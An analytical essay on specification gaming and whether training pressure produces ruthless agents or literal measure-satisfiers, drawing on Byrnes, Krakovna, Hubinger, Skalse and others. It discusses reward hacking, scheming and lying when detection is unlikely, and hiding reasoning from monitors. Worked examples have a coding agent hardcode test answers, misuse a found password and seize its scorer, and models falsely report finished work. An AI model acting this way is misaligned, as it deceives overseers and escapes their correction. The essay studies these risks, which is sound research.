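# Does optimisation pressure produce ruthless goal pursuit or literal satisfaction of a measure?

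## What are the two readings of a system that games its objective?

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies an AI system's stated objective without achieving the result its designers intended. This definition comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020), an article from the AI company DeepMind that drew on a collection of around 60 cases, including one involving a racing boat and another involving a robot arm.

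The boat example comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes an agent trained to play the video game CoastRunners. Most people take the goal of the game to be finishing the race quickly and ahead of the others. But the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course, and OpenAI trained the agent on the points. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over the same three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20% more than human players.

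Popov and colleagues (2017), in *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation*, wanted a simulated robot arm to pick up one LEGO brick and stack it on another within 7.5 seconds. Rewarding only finished stacks taught the arm nothing, because random movement almost never produces a stack. So they also rewarded the earlier steps, giving 0.125 for reaching the brick, 0.25 for lifting it and 1 for stacking it. In one version, the program calculated the lifting reward from the wrong point on the brick, and the arm learned to flip the brick over. Krakovna and colleagues say that point was the bottom face, which ends up on top when the brick is upside down. In another faulty version, the arm would not stack the brick, because stacking ended the reward for holding it before the reward for the stack arrived.

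Krakovna and colleagues attribute such cases to a badly specified task rather than a flaw in the learning algorithm. They see the same ingenuity in move 37, the Go program AlphaGo's startling move against the champion Lee Sedol. This explanation leaves open what kind of system games its objective. Some researchers see an early form of ruthlessness, meaning the pursuit of an outcome by any available means. Others see literal-mindedness, because the boat did only what earned points.

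The two readings are easy to confuse. Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, has cited the DeepMind article for both. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he used it to illustrate "literal genie" failures, in which an AI follows a specification literally instead of with common sense. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he used it as evidence that agents built to plan and maximise are ruthless by default.

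### Reward, measure and pressure

Both agents learned by reinforcement learning. A program tries actions and receives a number, the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the program to make actions that led to high reward more likely. In language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, this step comes late in training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) explain in the second *International AI Safety Report*. The model is first pretrained by imitative learning. It learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, and so to produce roughly what a human writer would have written in the same place. Reinforcement learning then makes outputs that earn high reward more likely. The reward can come from human raters or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check.

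The difference between the two readings would have mattered in the boat example. One remedy OpenAI proposed was to have agents learn from human players, since nearly all humans would try to finish the course.

A reward is a measure, or proxy, that training scores in place of what the designers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) formalises this relation. In simpler notation than the paper's, let U(x, y) be the true worth of output y in situation x, which nobody can observe directly, and let M(x, y) be the measured reward. M is misspecified whenever it ranks outputs differently from U. For the robot arm, U ranks a stacked brick far above a flipped one, and a flipped brick no higher than one left alone, but M rewarded the flip.

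Optimisation pressure is the force with which training, or any search, favours whatever raises M. It comes in degrees. Developers who train a language model on human ratings commonly maximise

expected M − β × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a statistical one, the KL divergence, and β sets how much it counts. A large β keeps the model close to its old behaviour. A small one lets training go wherever M is high, including odd corners where M and U have parted company. Wang and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It also means that better algorithms can make things worse: a poor one may miss the loophole that a very good one finds.

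Many people use "reward hacking" for any cheating by a model. In *Steve Byrnes's Shortform*, Byrnes objects that a model in everyday use receives no reward when it lies to a user, and asks whether people are confusing reward hacking with "ruthless consequentialism". (In this literature, consequentialist planning is a kind of computation that chooses actions by their expected effects on a desired outcome, and is unrelated to the ethical theory.) METR, an organisation that tests AI models, accepts the loose usage, but notes in a footnote quoted in *Confusion around the term reward hacking* that models get no reward for their scores on its tests, so cheating there is evidence of what they learned earlier. "Specification gaming" is the safer name for gaming a measure in general. Reward tampering is narrower and means changing the mechanism that computes the reward, as if the boat had rewritten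 its own score counter.

### The training process and the trained system

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes what a system is optimised to do, for example by training, from what the system itself optimises for when it acts. Its example is a bottle cap, which holds water in very well because a human designer searched through possible caps for one that would, although the cap itself does no searching.

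Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser only if it internally searches through outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective represented inside it. Training sometimes produces such a system, called a learned optimiser. Nobody writes down its objective, which is whatever happened to do well in training. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that is rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may learn to seek doors or to seek red things, and its training record will look the same either way. The difference appears in a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors.

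The boat would have circled in the same way whether it was searching internally for points or following a fixed rule to turn whenever the targets came into view, so the circling does not show which it was doing. Whether a system is an optimiser depends on the algorithm inside it, and behaviour is at best indirect evidence of that algorithm.

In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes makes the related complaint that people talk about optimisation pressure as if it were an outside force acting on a superintelligent AI. He argues that such an AI will optimise what it wants to optimise and leave the rest alone. Once training has ended, any search still going on is run by the system itself.

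### Where the readings part

Literal satisfaction means meeting the measure in the easiest way and then stopping, with no further aim. Ruthless pursuit means using whatever means are most likely to secure an outcome, limited only by considerations that are part of the goal. We should therefore expect different behaviour from a system depending on which reading is correct.

| | Literal satisfaction | Ruthless pursuit |
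|---|---|---|
| Once the measure is met | Stops | Carries on if further effort makes the outcome larger or more certain |
| Means it rejects | Any that cost more than the cheapest route that passes | Any that serve the outcome less well, or that the goal itself rules out |
| Resources | Uses what the task takes | Gathers access, money or computing power wherever they would help |
| People in the way | Disregards them unless the measure counts them | Persuades, deceives or disables them when that helps |
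| Other settings | Meets whatever someone checks there | Carries the same aim across |

Whether a system stops can distinguish the two readings only if the measure has a maximum. The boat could always earn more points by going round again, so under either reading it would circle for as long as the game ran. A set of pass-or-fail tests has a maximum score, which is one reason programming tasks are better evidence than racing games.

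Damage to bystanders is also weak evidence. The boat rammed other boats without lowering its score, which shows indifference to them, but that is consistent with both readings. Effort aimed specifically at people who could interfere with the outcome would be much stronger evidence.

Deception is hard to assign to either reading, because if a reviewer's impression is part of the check, making poor work look good may simply be the easiest way to pass. Ryan Greenblatt described something like this in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), after long use of Anthropic's models Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On large, loosely specified tasks, the models would stop early and claim to have finished, and they tended to skip parts that were both tricky and hard to check. Greenblatt suspects that this behaviour comes from a mix of learned drives and rules of thumb rather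 than a coherent goal. This is one user's experience on unusually hard tasks, but it shows how a model can produce misleading output without any larger plan.

### One coding agent, two readings

Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent, a language model that can edit files and run commands, to repair a function that converts dates and to make the project's twelve tests pass. A program called the scorer runs the tests and records a pass if all twelve succeed. The agent cannot find the bug. It writes a function that recognises the twelve dates in the tests and returns the expected answers.

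Both readings can explain why the system gives a list of twelve answers. On the literal reading, the list is the easiest way to pass, while on the ruthless reading, the system chooses it because it is more certain to pass than another hour of debugging.

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) gives a general reason for the overlap. It treats reinforcement learning as selection among patterns of computation inside a model, in which a pattern gains influence when the actions it leads to earn reward. Its example is also a coding agent, rewarded for the number of tests passed plus a score from a second model that judges the work. An agent that seeks reward for its own sake will do whatever scores best. An agent with a distant goal will do the same, because it has to score well to survive training and gain influence later. A patchwork of narrow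 habits, each fitted to one kind of check, can end up doing so too. Reward alone cannot favour one of these over another while they all behave alike. Their behaviour after release can still differ greatly, which is the main point of a follow-up post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*.

In the dates example, suppose the tests now pass, the agent has six hours of computing time left, and a configuration file contains a password to the company's servers. A literal agent reports success and ends the session. A ruthless agent would keep working, with the password's help, to protect the pass from anything that might still undo it, such as a colleague reading the code and rejecting it or the overnight run using fresh dates.

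Next the programmer announces that the old tests were too weak and that stricter ones are coming tomorrow. A literal agent would treat these as a new check to meet, perhaps with a longer list. An agent whose goal is to keep the recorded pass has a reason to stop the change, or to get at the new tests first.

Finally, the programmer gives the agent a different job, writing a project summary that no program can grade. The literal agent writes whatever will pass a quick look. The ruthless agent uses the summary to serve its old aim, if that aim extended beyond the original task. It might not have, because an agent could be willing to do anything to pass the current tests without having any goal beyond them.

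### Mixtures, and error with no aim

As that last case suggests, the two readings can combine, because a score is itself an outcome that a system can pursue ruthlessly. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) discusses systems that aim above all to do well in training and evaluation. Whether training on a reward gives a system this aim is disputed, but systems that had it would combine traits from both readings. They would often be easy to satisfy and short-sighted. One that cared only about the reward for its current task would inform on another copy of itself if doing so were rewarded. Yet the post argues that a sufficiently capable one might still take control from humans, once force became the most reliable way to guarantee even a modest score.

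A failure may also have no stable aim behind it. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, found a way to put a number on this. They generally gave a model the same task at least 30 times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the part of the error that repeats from run to run, and variance is the part that changes. Their "error-incoherence" is variance divided by total error, so it ranges from 0, where the model's mistakes are perfectly consistent, to 1, where all of the error is variance. If the model's code fails a single software test in every run, bias² is 1, variance is 0 and incoherence is 0. If it passes in half the runs, bias² and variance are both 0.25 and incoherence is 0.5.

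The models were Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all from 2025 and well behind those of late 2026. Their failures on science questions, software repairs and safety questionnaires became more incoherent the longer they reasoned or the more actions they took. Larger Qwen3 models erred more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions but less consistently on the hardest, though the results on the hardest questions were noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

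That is a reason not to assume that every bad result reflects an aim. It does little to distinguish literal from ruthless cheating, because habitual cheating of either kind would recur from run to run and count as bias. In the software tasks, where unit tests determined what counted as an error, an agent that fooled the tests would have registered no error.

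## Why might training for results produce a ruthless agent?

In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (February 2026), Steve Byrnes argues that a superintelligent AI will be a ruthless sociopath unless somebody invents a way to prevent it. He means that it will lie, cheat and steal whenever it gains by doing so, and will not care whether anyone lives or dies. His argument is about agents that learn by reinforcement, plan ahead with their own model of the world, and use a component called a critic to estimate how good each plan is. He thinks human brains work roughly like this, but today's language models do not.

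The argument has four premises:

1. Some future AI will do things that random action would almost never achieve, such as building up a company over several years or inventing a new science. Something must explain how it finds the actions that work.
2. Only two explanations work in practice: consequentialist planning, which searches for actions that bring about a wanted outcome, and imitative learning, which copies what a skilled human would do.
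3. Planning looks for any means to its objective, so it is ruthless by default.
4. Superintelligence has to go far beyond what humans have already worked out. Imitation cannot go that far, so superintelligence needs planning at full power.

If all four hold, it makes little difference whether superintelligence develops from language models or, as Byrnes expects, from something else. He does not object to ruthless planning in itself, and is happy for programs that play chess or design chips to use it.

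One commenter complained that the argument is about a hypothetical machine that worried people invented because it was worrying. Byrnes takes the machine seriously because an AI that could work out new things without human help would be worth a fortune, so somebody will keep trying to build one. The premise that its successes would need an explanation is close to a truism, and most of the dispute is about the other three premises.

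### From "it is bad to lie" to "it is bad to get caught"

Byrnes argues that planning turns mild objectives into extreme ones. "It's good if the human is happy" becomes an instruction to make the human as likely as possible to be happy, and forcibly drugging the human scores well by that measure. Similarly, "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

The change in the rule about lying comes from what a reward can respond to. Programmers who want honesty can subtract reward when they notice a lie, but they cannot subtract it for a lie they miss. Suppose an honest report earns an agent 1 point, a successful lie earns 3, and a lie that someone notices costs 5. If the chance of detection is p, a lie earns on average

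3(1 − p) − 5p = 3 − 8p,

which is more than 1 whenever p is below a quarter. An agent that never lies gives up those points. An agent that lies only when detection is unlikely collects them, and training strengthens whatever earned the higher score.

To lie selectively, an agent must be able to judge when detection is unlikely. An agent without that ability can only respond to the average detection rate, and it does best by being honest if the programmers notice more than a quarter of all lies. So the problem should get worse as agents become better at understanding the people who check them. Byrnes (2025), in *"Behaviorist" RL reward functions lead to scheming*, applies this point to almost every reward function in the reinforcement learning and language model literature. He expects such rewards eventually to produce an AI that acts docile while secretly looking for a chance to do something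 terrible.

### What the gaming examples are evidence of

As evidence for the third premise, Byrnes cites the specification gaming that Krakovna and colleagues describe and the experience of people who built reinforcement learning agents and planning programs in the 2010s. He says these people know that such algorithms are ruthless when they work at all.

The boat that circled the lagoon and the arm that flipped its brick show that only the score guided the search. The designers' unstated wishes had no influence, and that indifference is part of what Byrnes means by ruthlessness. But both agents also did exactly what literal satisfaction predicts. Neither interfered with anyone who might have stopped it, and neither could have, because their simulations contained nothing that corresponded to the programmers.

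Byrnes's hypothetical cases include both ruthless goal pursuit and literal satisfaction of a measure. In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025), he criticises a proposal by David Silver and Richard Sutton, two pioneers of reinforcement learning. Under their proposal, a user might ask an agent to improve their fitness, and the agent's reward would depend on the user's heart rate, sleep and number of steps. Byrnes points out that the agent could attach the user's step tracker to a paint shaker. It could also force the user to exercise for ever on pain of death, and stop the user from switching it off. The paint shaker is close to literal satisfaction, while the forced exercise is ruthless pursuit. An agent with a paint shaker would have little reason to force the user to exercise, unless it was also trying to protect its step count from interference.

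Byrnes attributes the difference to the ability to plan around people. Programmers currently deal with gaming by switching the agent off, changing the reward or the training environment, and trying again. He thinks this works well and will keep working for a while, but that a good enough planner would treat their intervention as another obstacle, as someone who expects the cafeteria to be closed packs a lunch. It might hide what it was doing until the programmers could no longer stop it.

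The boat could never have done anything like this, so it is no evidence either way. Specification gaming supports the claim that reinforcement learning does not pass on the designers' intentions. The claim that an agent will defend its aims against its designers rests on reasoning about what good planners do and, separately, on theorems about power-seeking.

### What a planner can care about

A planner of the kind Byrnes describes judges plans using a critic rather than the reward itself. The critic has learned to predict reward and can be wrong about situations it has never met. Byrnes's example is a person who refuses a highly addictive drug because their learned estimate of taking it is low, even though the brain's reward system would score the drug highly. He counts this mismatch as a further danger, because an agent might edit its own reward function for similar reasons.

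One critic, commenting on *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, argues that whether a planner is ruthless depends on which concepts it values. In the critic's description, the planner maximises V(z), where z is its own learned description of a situation and V is the score it gives to that description. The concepts that V scores highly could in principle include honesty, obedience or keeping promises.

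The same commenter acknowledged that a long search for plans that score well on honesty may turn up plans that the agent wrongly rates as honest. But a planner with that weakness would also fail at ordinary work, because it would keep choosing plans that looked good only because of errors in its model of the world. The techniques that fix this to make the agent competent might also make its values more robust. That is a hopeful guess, and nobody in the discussion offered an experiment to support it.

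Joe Carlsmith, in an essay in the series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, proposes motives that apply to actions instead of outcomes. An agent with such a motive would not do something if doing it would be a lie. It would not be trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, or even the number of its own lies, so it would refuse to lie now even if that led it to tell five lies later. Such an agent could still do a lot of planning. Carlsmith accepts that companies will want AIs that pursue long-term results, and would like those AIs to pursue them because they were instructed to, with "make money" and "don't break the law" both counting as instructions.

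The standard reply, known as the "nearest unblocked neighbor", is that an AI that wants an outcome badly enough but will not lie to get it will look for the closest thing to a lie that its rule does not cover. Carlsmith thinks this worry is real, but that its seriousness depends on how many routes to power the AI has. An AI that could take over the world in a thousand ways loses little by giving up the dishonest ones, but if it has only a few risky options, a moderate reluctance may be enough to stop it. This is more reassuring about the AIs of the next few years than about superintelligence, which is what Byrnes is discussing.

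So planning does not make ruthlessness inevitable. Byrnes thinks there is probably a way to build powerful planners that are not ruthless, and he is working on finding it. The disagreement is about what ordinary training will produce in the meantime. The arithmetic about lying leaves out Carlsmith's point that a language model learns what honesty is from human writing before it is rewarded for anything, so its motives can attach to a concept it already has. An agent that learned everything from reward would not start with that concept.

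### Human beings

Humans plan, and most are not ruthless. Some commenters doubted the claim about ruthlessness and pointed to wars, colonial atrocities and factory farming. Byrnes answered with a thought experiment in which a retired hospice nurse is snowed in with her dying daughter, and nobody will ever know how she behaves. He predicts that more than nine in ten people in her place would comfort the daughter, although they would gain nothing by it. He agrees that people can be callous and cruel, especially to their enemies, but that is not what he means by a ruthless sociopath.

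Byrnes's explanation is that the human brain has an unusual reward function. A person with no social instincts who sees a man queue for ice cream learns only that queuing is a way to get ice cream. Most people also feel some pull to do what others do, especially people they admire, and Byrnes thinks this pull is innate. Nobody knows how to write the equivalent for a machine. He allows that the equivalent might not be enough, since becoming kind may also require growing up in a human body, among other people, at human speed.

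The claim that planning is ruthless by default applies only to planning that serves the kinds of reward programmers currently know how to write.

One commenter argued that an AI would not need a special reward function to become a good ally. Our ancestors did better if they seemed to be good allies, which made most of them into good allies, and the commenter thought similar pressure would probably do the same to AIs. Byrnes replied that this comparison confuses two processes. Natural selection shaped the human reward function over many generations, and each brain then learned from that function within a lifetime. In Byrnes's view, training an AI corresponds to the learning within a lifetime. Programmers write the AI's reward function by hand, so no process selects for a kind one.

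He may be drawing this distinction too sharply. When programmers dislike what an agent does, change its reward and train it again, they are crudely searching over reward functions. But their search is very short compared with evolution, and they judge agents only by behaviour they can see.

### Strategy stealing

Byrnes doubts that overseers could simply train AIs not to deceive, mainly for the reasons in his post on "behaviorist" reward functions, but also because of the strategy-stealing argument. He compares an ordinary person, who falls in love and enjoys children's company, with an equally capable schemer who cares only about having as many grandchildren as possible. The schemer can notice and copy whatever the ordinary person does that leads to grandchildren, and can also do things the ordinary person would refuse to do, so the schemer should end up with at least as many. In the same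 way, he argues, reward should at best be neutral between an honest AI and a ruthless one that imitates it, and will more probably favour the ruthless one.

Byrnes thinks two limits explain why evolution, an apparent counterexample, gave us love and curiosity as ends in themselves. Natural selection could not build a drive for grandchildren as such into a brain, and people are not good enough at long-term planning for such a drive to be effective. He expects neither limit to apply to a superintelligent AI in training.

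The commenter who had raised selection pressure objected that copying takes effort. Someone who only pretended to care about their friends, and exploited them whenever it was safe, would have to keep track of both the pretence and the truth, and would eventually slip. In a cult, the easiest way to look like a true believer is to become one. An AI's overseers would also have advantages that friends lack, since they could watch everything it did, examine its internal workings and test it in invented situations. Their methods could also improve as the AI did.

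In the earlier arithmetic, harsher penalties help a good deal. If a detected lie loses 50 points instead of 5, lying raises the expected score only when the chance of detection is below 2 in 53, or just under 4%. But the threshold stays above zero however large the penalty, so an agent that can tell a real opportunity from a test can still gain by lying.

Byrnes expects a superintelligent AI to be able to do this, and notes that language models already sometimes recognise when somebody is testing them. He does not think that keeping two stories straight is hard, since people switch between talking about a television character and talking about the actor. He suggests that lying tires us because most of us feel bad about it. His argument assumes that overseers cannot read the AI's thoughts, which he admits is an important caveat. But if they could, he thinks they would find scheming and have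 no good way to fix it, because training again from scratch would give the same result and training against the detector would teach the AI to hide its thoughts.

But strategy stealing shows only that the ruthless agent does no worse than the honest one. If the two score the same, reward favours neither, as Mallen and Shlegeris's selection model also implies. Training might then keep whichever pattern the model started with, which for a language model could well be the honest one. Training would favour honesty if concealment slightly lowered the score, or scheming if a few unnoticed lies raised it. Neither side in the discussion measured either effect.

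### The sealed box

In response to Byrnes's claim that only planning and imitation can explain great feats, a commenter suggested two other routes. A language model could think for a long time, write up its best conclusions and train on them. Or programmers could place language models inside a larger conventional program that directed their work. Byrnes replied that if another approach had a real chance of leading to superintelligence, many people would be working on it and he would have heard of it. That is weak evidence that planning and imitation are the only two options. His stronger argument is a test that he thinks every alternative would fail.

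If millions of language models were sealed in a box with a virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years, with no new human data, would they develop new sciences and technologies, as humans did between 30,000 BC and today?

Byrnes thinks this is impossible for language models as we know them. The models would first need somewhere to keep what they discovered. They could keep it in the context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, but models cope badly with a large body of interconnected ideas that wasn't in their training data. He imagines a model trained before linear algebra existed that has to answer hard questions about eigenvectors and dual spaces using only notes.

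Victor Levoso, another commenter, asked whether competent adults who could remember only the last hour might still invent anything if they took obsessive notes. Byrnes thought it was hopeless, because a newcomer needs much longer than an hour to absorb the concepts of linear algebra, so nobody would ever get far enough to add to them.

The discoveries would therefore have to go into the model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, through repeated updates. If the models choose which ideas to keep using only their own judgement, some mistakes get in, later work builds on them, and after enough rounds the whole system produces nonsense. To prevent this, the updates need some ground truth. Byrnes says that this amounts to an objective function, and that after centuries of training on it, almost nothing would remain of the decency that the models had picked up from human text.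 He concludes that a box that worked would either have ruthless planners in it from the start or produce them along the way.

Levoso thought the example worked against Byrnes, because humans in the box would succeed, so a model that failed would be a poor imitation of a human. A better imitation might invent things as people do and keep human social instincts. Byrnes answered that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and also Joe after a month of studying category theory, but not the learning that took Joe from one to the other, at least not well enough to repeat it in a subject nobody has yet invented. In *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (2026), he adds that if engineers did get a model to keep learning, the learning would come from the program that collected data and updated the weights in a loop, not from imitation.

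Another commenter proposed continuing character training, in which developers teach a model to behave like a decent person, for as long as the model keeps learning. The commenter put the chance that this would keep human-like AIs nice at more than 50%, but was more nervous about superintelligence. With an amount P of original training and N of later training, the original share of the total is P / (P + N), which shrinks towards zero as N grows. But if a tenth of all later training is character training, its share stays at about a tenth however long the box is shut. Its influence could still fade, since the other nine tenths might train the model in the opposite direction. Inside the box, the models would also have to write their own character lessons, so Byrnes's worry about accumulating mistakes would apply to their values as well as their science.

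Byrnes's argument is weaker where it moves from "the box needs an objective function" to "the box will produce ruthless agents". Suppose he is right that the box needs a ground truth, such as whether a proof is valid or a bridge stays up. Training on that measure might produce agents that will do anything to get a pass, or agents that check proofs and build bridges and have no further aim. The box may show that imitation is not enough, but it cannot also settle what replaces imitation, so Byrnes has to assume the ruthless reading of optimisation pressure to reach his conclusion.

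### How much of a language model is imitation?

Byrnes concedes that today's language models are not ruthless all the time. He attributes this to their getting most of their ability from imitation. The other main source is reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, which uses automatic checks. In *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026), he describes the contribution of this kind of training as large, but that of imitation as much larger.

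Byrnes argues that a model can learn from every word in imitative learning, whereas in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of words and get feedback only on whether the answer was right. He estimates that even if half of all training compute went to verifiable rewards, they might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also notes that models still reason in mostly readable language. The reward generally doesn't depend on how the reasoning reads, so a model shaped mainly by reward should have drifted towards gibberish.

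He also cites Yue and colleagues (2025), who found that when a model with this training could solve a problem, the same model without it usually could too, given up to about a thousand attempts. To illustrate with a calculation based on one of his examples, suppose a model with random weights would succeed at a task once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts, imitation raises this to once in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%. If each bit is a doubling of the chance of success per attempt, imitation contributes log₂(10⁻³ / 10⁻¹⁰⁰) ≈ 322 bits and reinforcement learning contributes log₂(0.9 / 0.001) ≈ 10, although those ten bits turn a useless tool into a very good one.

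*ProRL* (Liu et al., 2025) reported the opposite result, in which the trained model solved problems that the original model failed however often it tried. Byrnes is not convinced that this required new abilities. If a problem takes twenty steps and a model gets each step right 10% of the time, it will succeed once in 10²⁰ attempts, which in practice means never. If training raises that 10% to 95%, the model succeeds about 36% of the time, without having learned any step it could not already do. He warns that all these experiments are old by the standards of the field and used open models that were well behind the best.

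Reinforcement learning makes up a growing share of training, as Levoso pointed out. In 2016 the AI researcher Yann LeCun compared machine learning to a cake on which reinforcement learning was the cherry. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 5* says that, with agents, its share of compute may now be larger than that comparison suggests, and Byrnes repeats a guess that it uses about 20% of training compute. But *RL in Name Only?* argues that researchers usually simplify the problem for language models so much that it hardly needs reinforcement learning methods. If so, using more compute for what is called reinforcement learning need not bring a matching increase in planning.

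Counting bits may be the wrong way to measure motives. One commenter observed that pretraining fills a model with facts that have nothing to do with what it will try to achieve, such as which pastry a particular bakery is known for. Reinforcement learning might add very little information and still change the model's goals. Byrnes agreed that he could not work out from first principles how quickly such training wears away a model's niceness. But he said that if so little of it already causes visible misbehaviour, that is a bad sign for models that get more. He says that Microsoft's 2023 Bing chatbot, which had no reinforcement learning, misbehaved badly but in a recognisably human way, while more recent models often misbehave by relentlessly pursuing a goal.

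In 2026, language models produced mathematical results that challenge this account. They made new findings on famous problems, including the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture, about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. If imitation explains these results, it can take models further beyond human work than Byrnes's argument suggests. If reinforcement learning explains them, training for results already produces some of the models' most impressive abilities, so his view implies that the models should be getting more ruthless.

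Byrnes replies that the results are small additions to a structure that humans built. A mathematician with the right background can quickly follow the new work on unit distances, which he compares to learning a stranger's name. But number theory took two centuries to develop into the Langlands programme, a web of conjectures that takes years to understand. Byrnes thinks that reinforcement learning can build knowledge on that scale, because the game-playing program AlphaZero overtook centuries of human chess and go by playing against itself, but he does not think that it has done so in language models. He is more cautious about the Jacobian conjecture, since nobody had released the model's reasoning and mathematicians were still puzzled about how it had found the answer.

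But a proof that an expert can follow easily may still have been hard to find. Specialists had tried and failed to solve these problems, so the results count against any version of the argument in which imitative models can only rearrange known solutions. They do not refute the sealed box, because the models started with all of human mathematics. Mathematics also has both plentiful human examples and answers that a program can check, so it is hard to separate the effects of imitation from those of reward there. An AI could outdo every living mathematician without meeting the sealed-box standard, and Byrnes's argument would then imply only that the AI should be more ruthless the more of its skill had come from reinforcement learning.

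## Can literal pursuit of a measure itself become ruthless?

An agent that cares only about meeting a measure may still become ruthless, even though it has no wider ambition for people to get in the way of, because it can nearly always make a pass a little more certain by devoting more resources to it. Whether it stays harmless depends on how much it gains from the extra certainty and what it has to give up to get it.

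### When a higher score means a worse result

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. They compare policies, meaning complete rules for what to do in each situation. Let J_true(π) be the total true reward that policy π earns on average, and J_proxy(π) the total that the measure awards it. The two rewards are hackable if there is some pair of policies, π and π′, for which

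J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In other words, at least one change of behaviour raises the score and makes the real result worse.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. If the robot earns a point only for the attic, the reward is hackable, because the robot scores 1 for cleaning just the attic and 0 for cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. If the robot earns a point each for the attic and the bedroom, the reward is not hackable. The kitchen still earns nothing, but cleaning it is never worth more to the owner than cleaning a room that earns a point.

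Ignoring differences in value can cause the same trouble. Suppose the robot earns one point for any room, while the owner values the attic at 1, the bedroom at 1.5 and the kitchen at 2. This reward is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the kitchen is worth 3, because the robot earns more for the attic and bedroom together (two points) than for the kitchen alone (one point), while the owner prefers the kitchen (3 against 2.5).

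In these examples the robot either cleans a room or leaves it, but Skalse and colleagues prove that hardly any proxy is safe once policies can involve chance. Under the reward for the attic and bedroom, a robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 points, while one that always cleans the kitchen gets 0. The owner would prefer the second robot, because its work is worth 1 point to them and the first robot's is worth 0.5 on average. Across the full range of policies, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank all policies in the same order, or if one of them gives every policy the same value and so provides no guidance. For a finite list of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy that fits neither description.

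This is a very strict standard, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. A single wrongly ranked pair makes a proxy hackable, even if no training run would ever come across it. They point out that a dishwashing score would undervalue solving climate change, but this hardly matters because an agent learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to do that. The proof shows that training could exploit a hackable proxy, but not how likely this is.

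The definition also doesn't cover what a system wants, because a policy describes only behaviour. It doesn't measure harm either. A robot that skips the kitchen and a robot that locks its owner out of the house to protect its cleaning record both meet the definition, because in each case the measure ranks two policies in the wrong order.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun et al., 2025) instead defines hacking by what happens as optimisation pressure rises. One method it studies is best-of-n, in which a language model writes n answers and a program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Raising n increases the pressure. Hacking occurs if, beyond some value of n, the true quality of the chosen answers falls while their proxy scores keep rising.

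Suppose one answer in a hundred is worthless but exploits a flaw in the scoring, and so scores higher than every honest answer. Best-of-n will choose such an answer whenever the n answers include one, which has probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That is 1% for a single answer, about 10% for ten and 63% for a hundred. For small n, the benefit of having more honest answers to choose from may be worth this risk, but for large n it isn't.

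Khalaf and colleagues prove that, for best-of-n and similar methods, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. This result is weaker than their claim that hacking is inevitable, because quality can rise and then fall, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then recover.

In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes the same kinds of answers as before, and a simple program picks the one with the highest score. Nothing in this process pursues the score, so optimisation pressure can produce gamed results without a ruthless agent, or any agent with a goal.

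### The price of certainty

An agent that plans can do more than wait for a lucky answer. Take the coding agent from earlier, which has to make twelve tests pass, and suppose that it values

chance of passing − k × effort,

where k is the price it puts on a unit of effort. It has three options. The numbers here are invented.

| Option | Chance of passing | Effort | Value at k = 0.01 | Value at k = 0.001 |
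|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the function honestly | 0.60 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Write code that recognises the test dates | 0.95 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.949 |
| Seize the scorer | 0.999 | 30 | 0.699 | 0.969 |

When the penalty on effort, k, is high, the small cheat is clearly the better option, but when k is ten times smaller, seizing the scorer is better. The best option changes where 0.95 − k = 0.999 − 30k, which gives k = 0.049/29, or about 0.0017. The agent's goal is the same on either side of that value. It takes over the scorer because the extra 4.9 percentage points now outweigh the penalty for the extra effort, not because it wants power or dislikes the programmers.

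The total penalty for effort depends on the number of units as well as the penalty per unit, k, and a more capable agent may need fewer units. At k = 0.01, seizure becomes the best option once it takes less than 5.9 units of effort instead of 30. Better security has the opposite effect, and at k = 0.001 the agent goes back to the small cheat if the programmers can raise the effort of seizure above 50 units.

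A longer horizon has a similar effect. Suppose the agent expects N separate tests and must cheat separately on each one, but would keep control of the scorer after seizing it once. At k = 0.01, cheating every time is worth 0.94N and seizure is worth 0.999N − 0.3. Cheating is slightly better over five tests (4.70 against 4.695), but seizure is better over six or more. An agent that cared only about its current test would never seize the scorer with these values.

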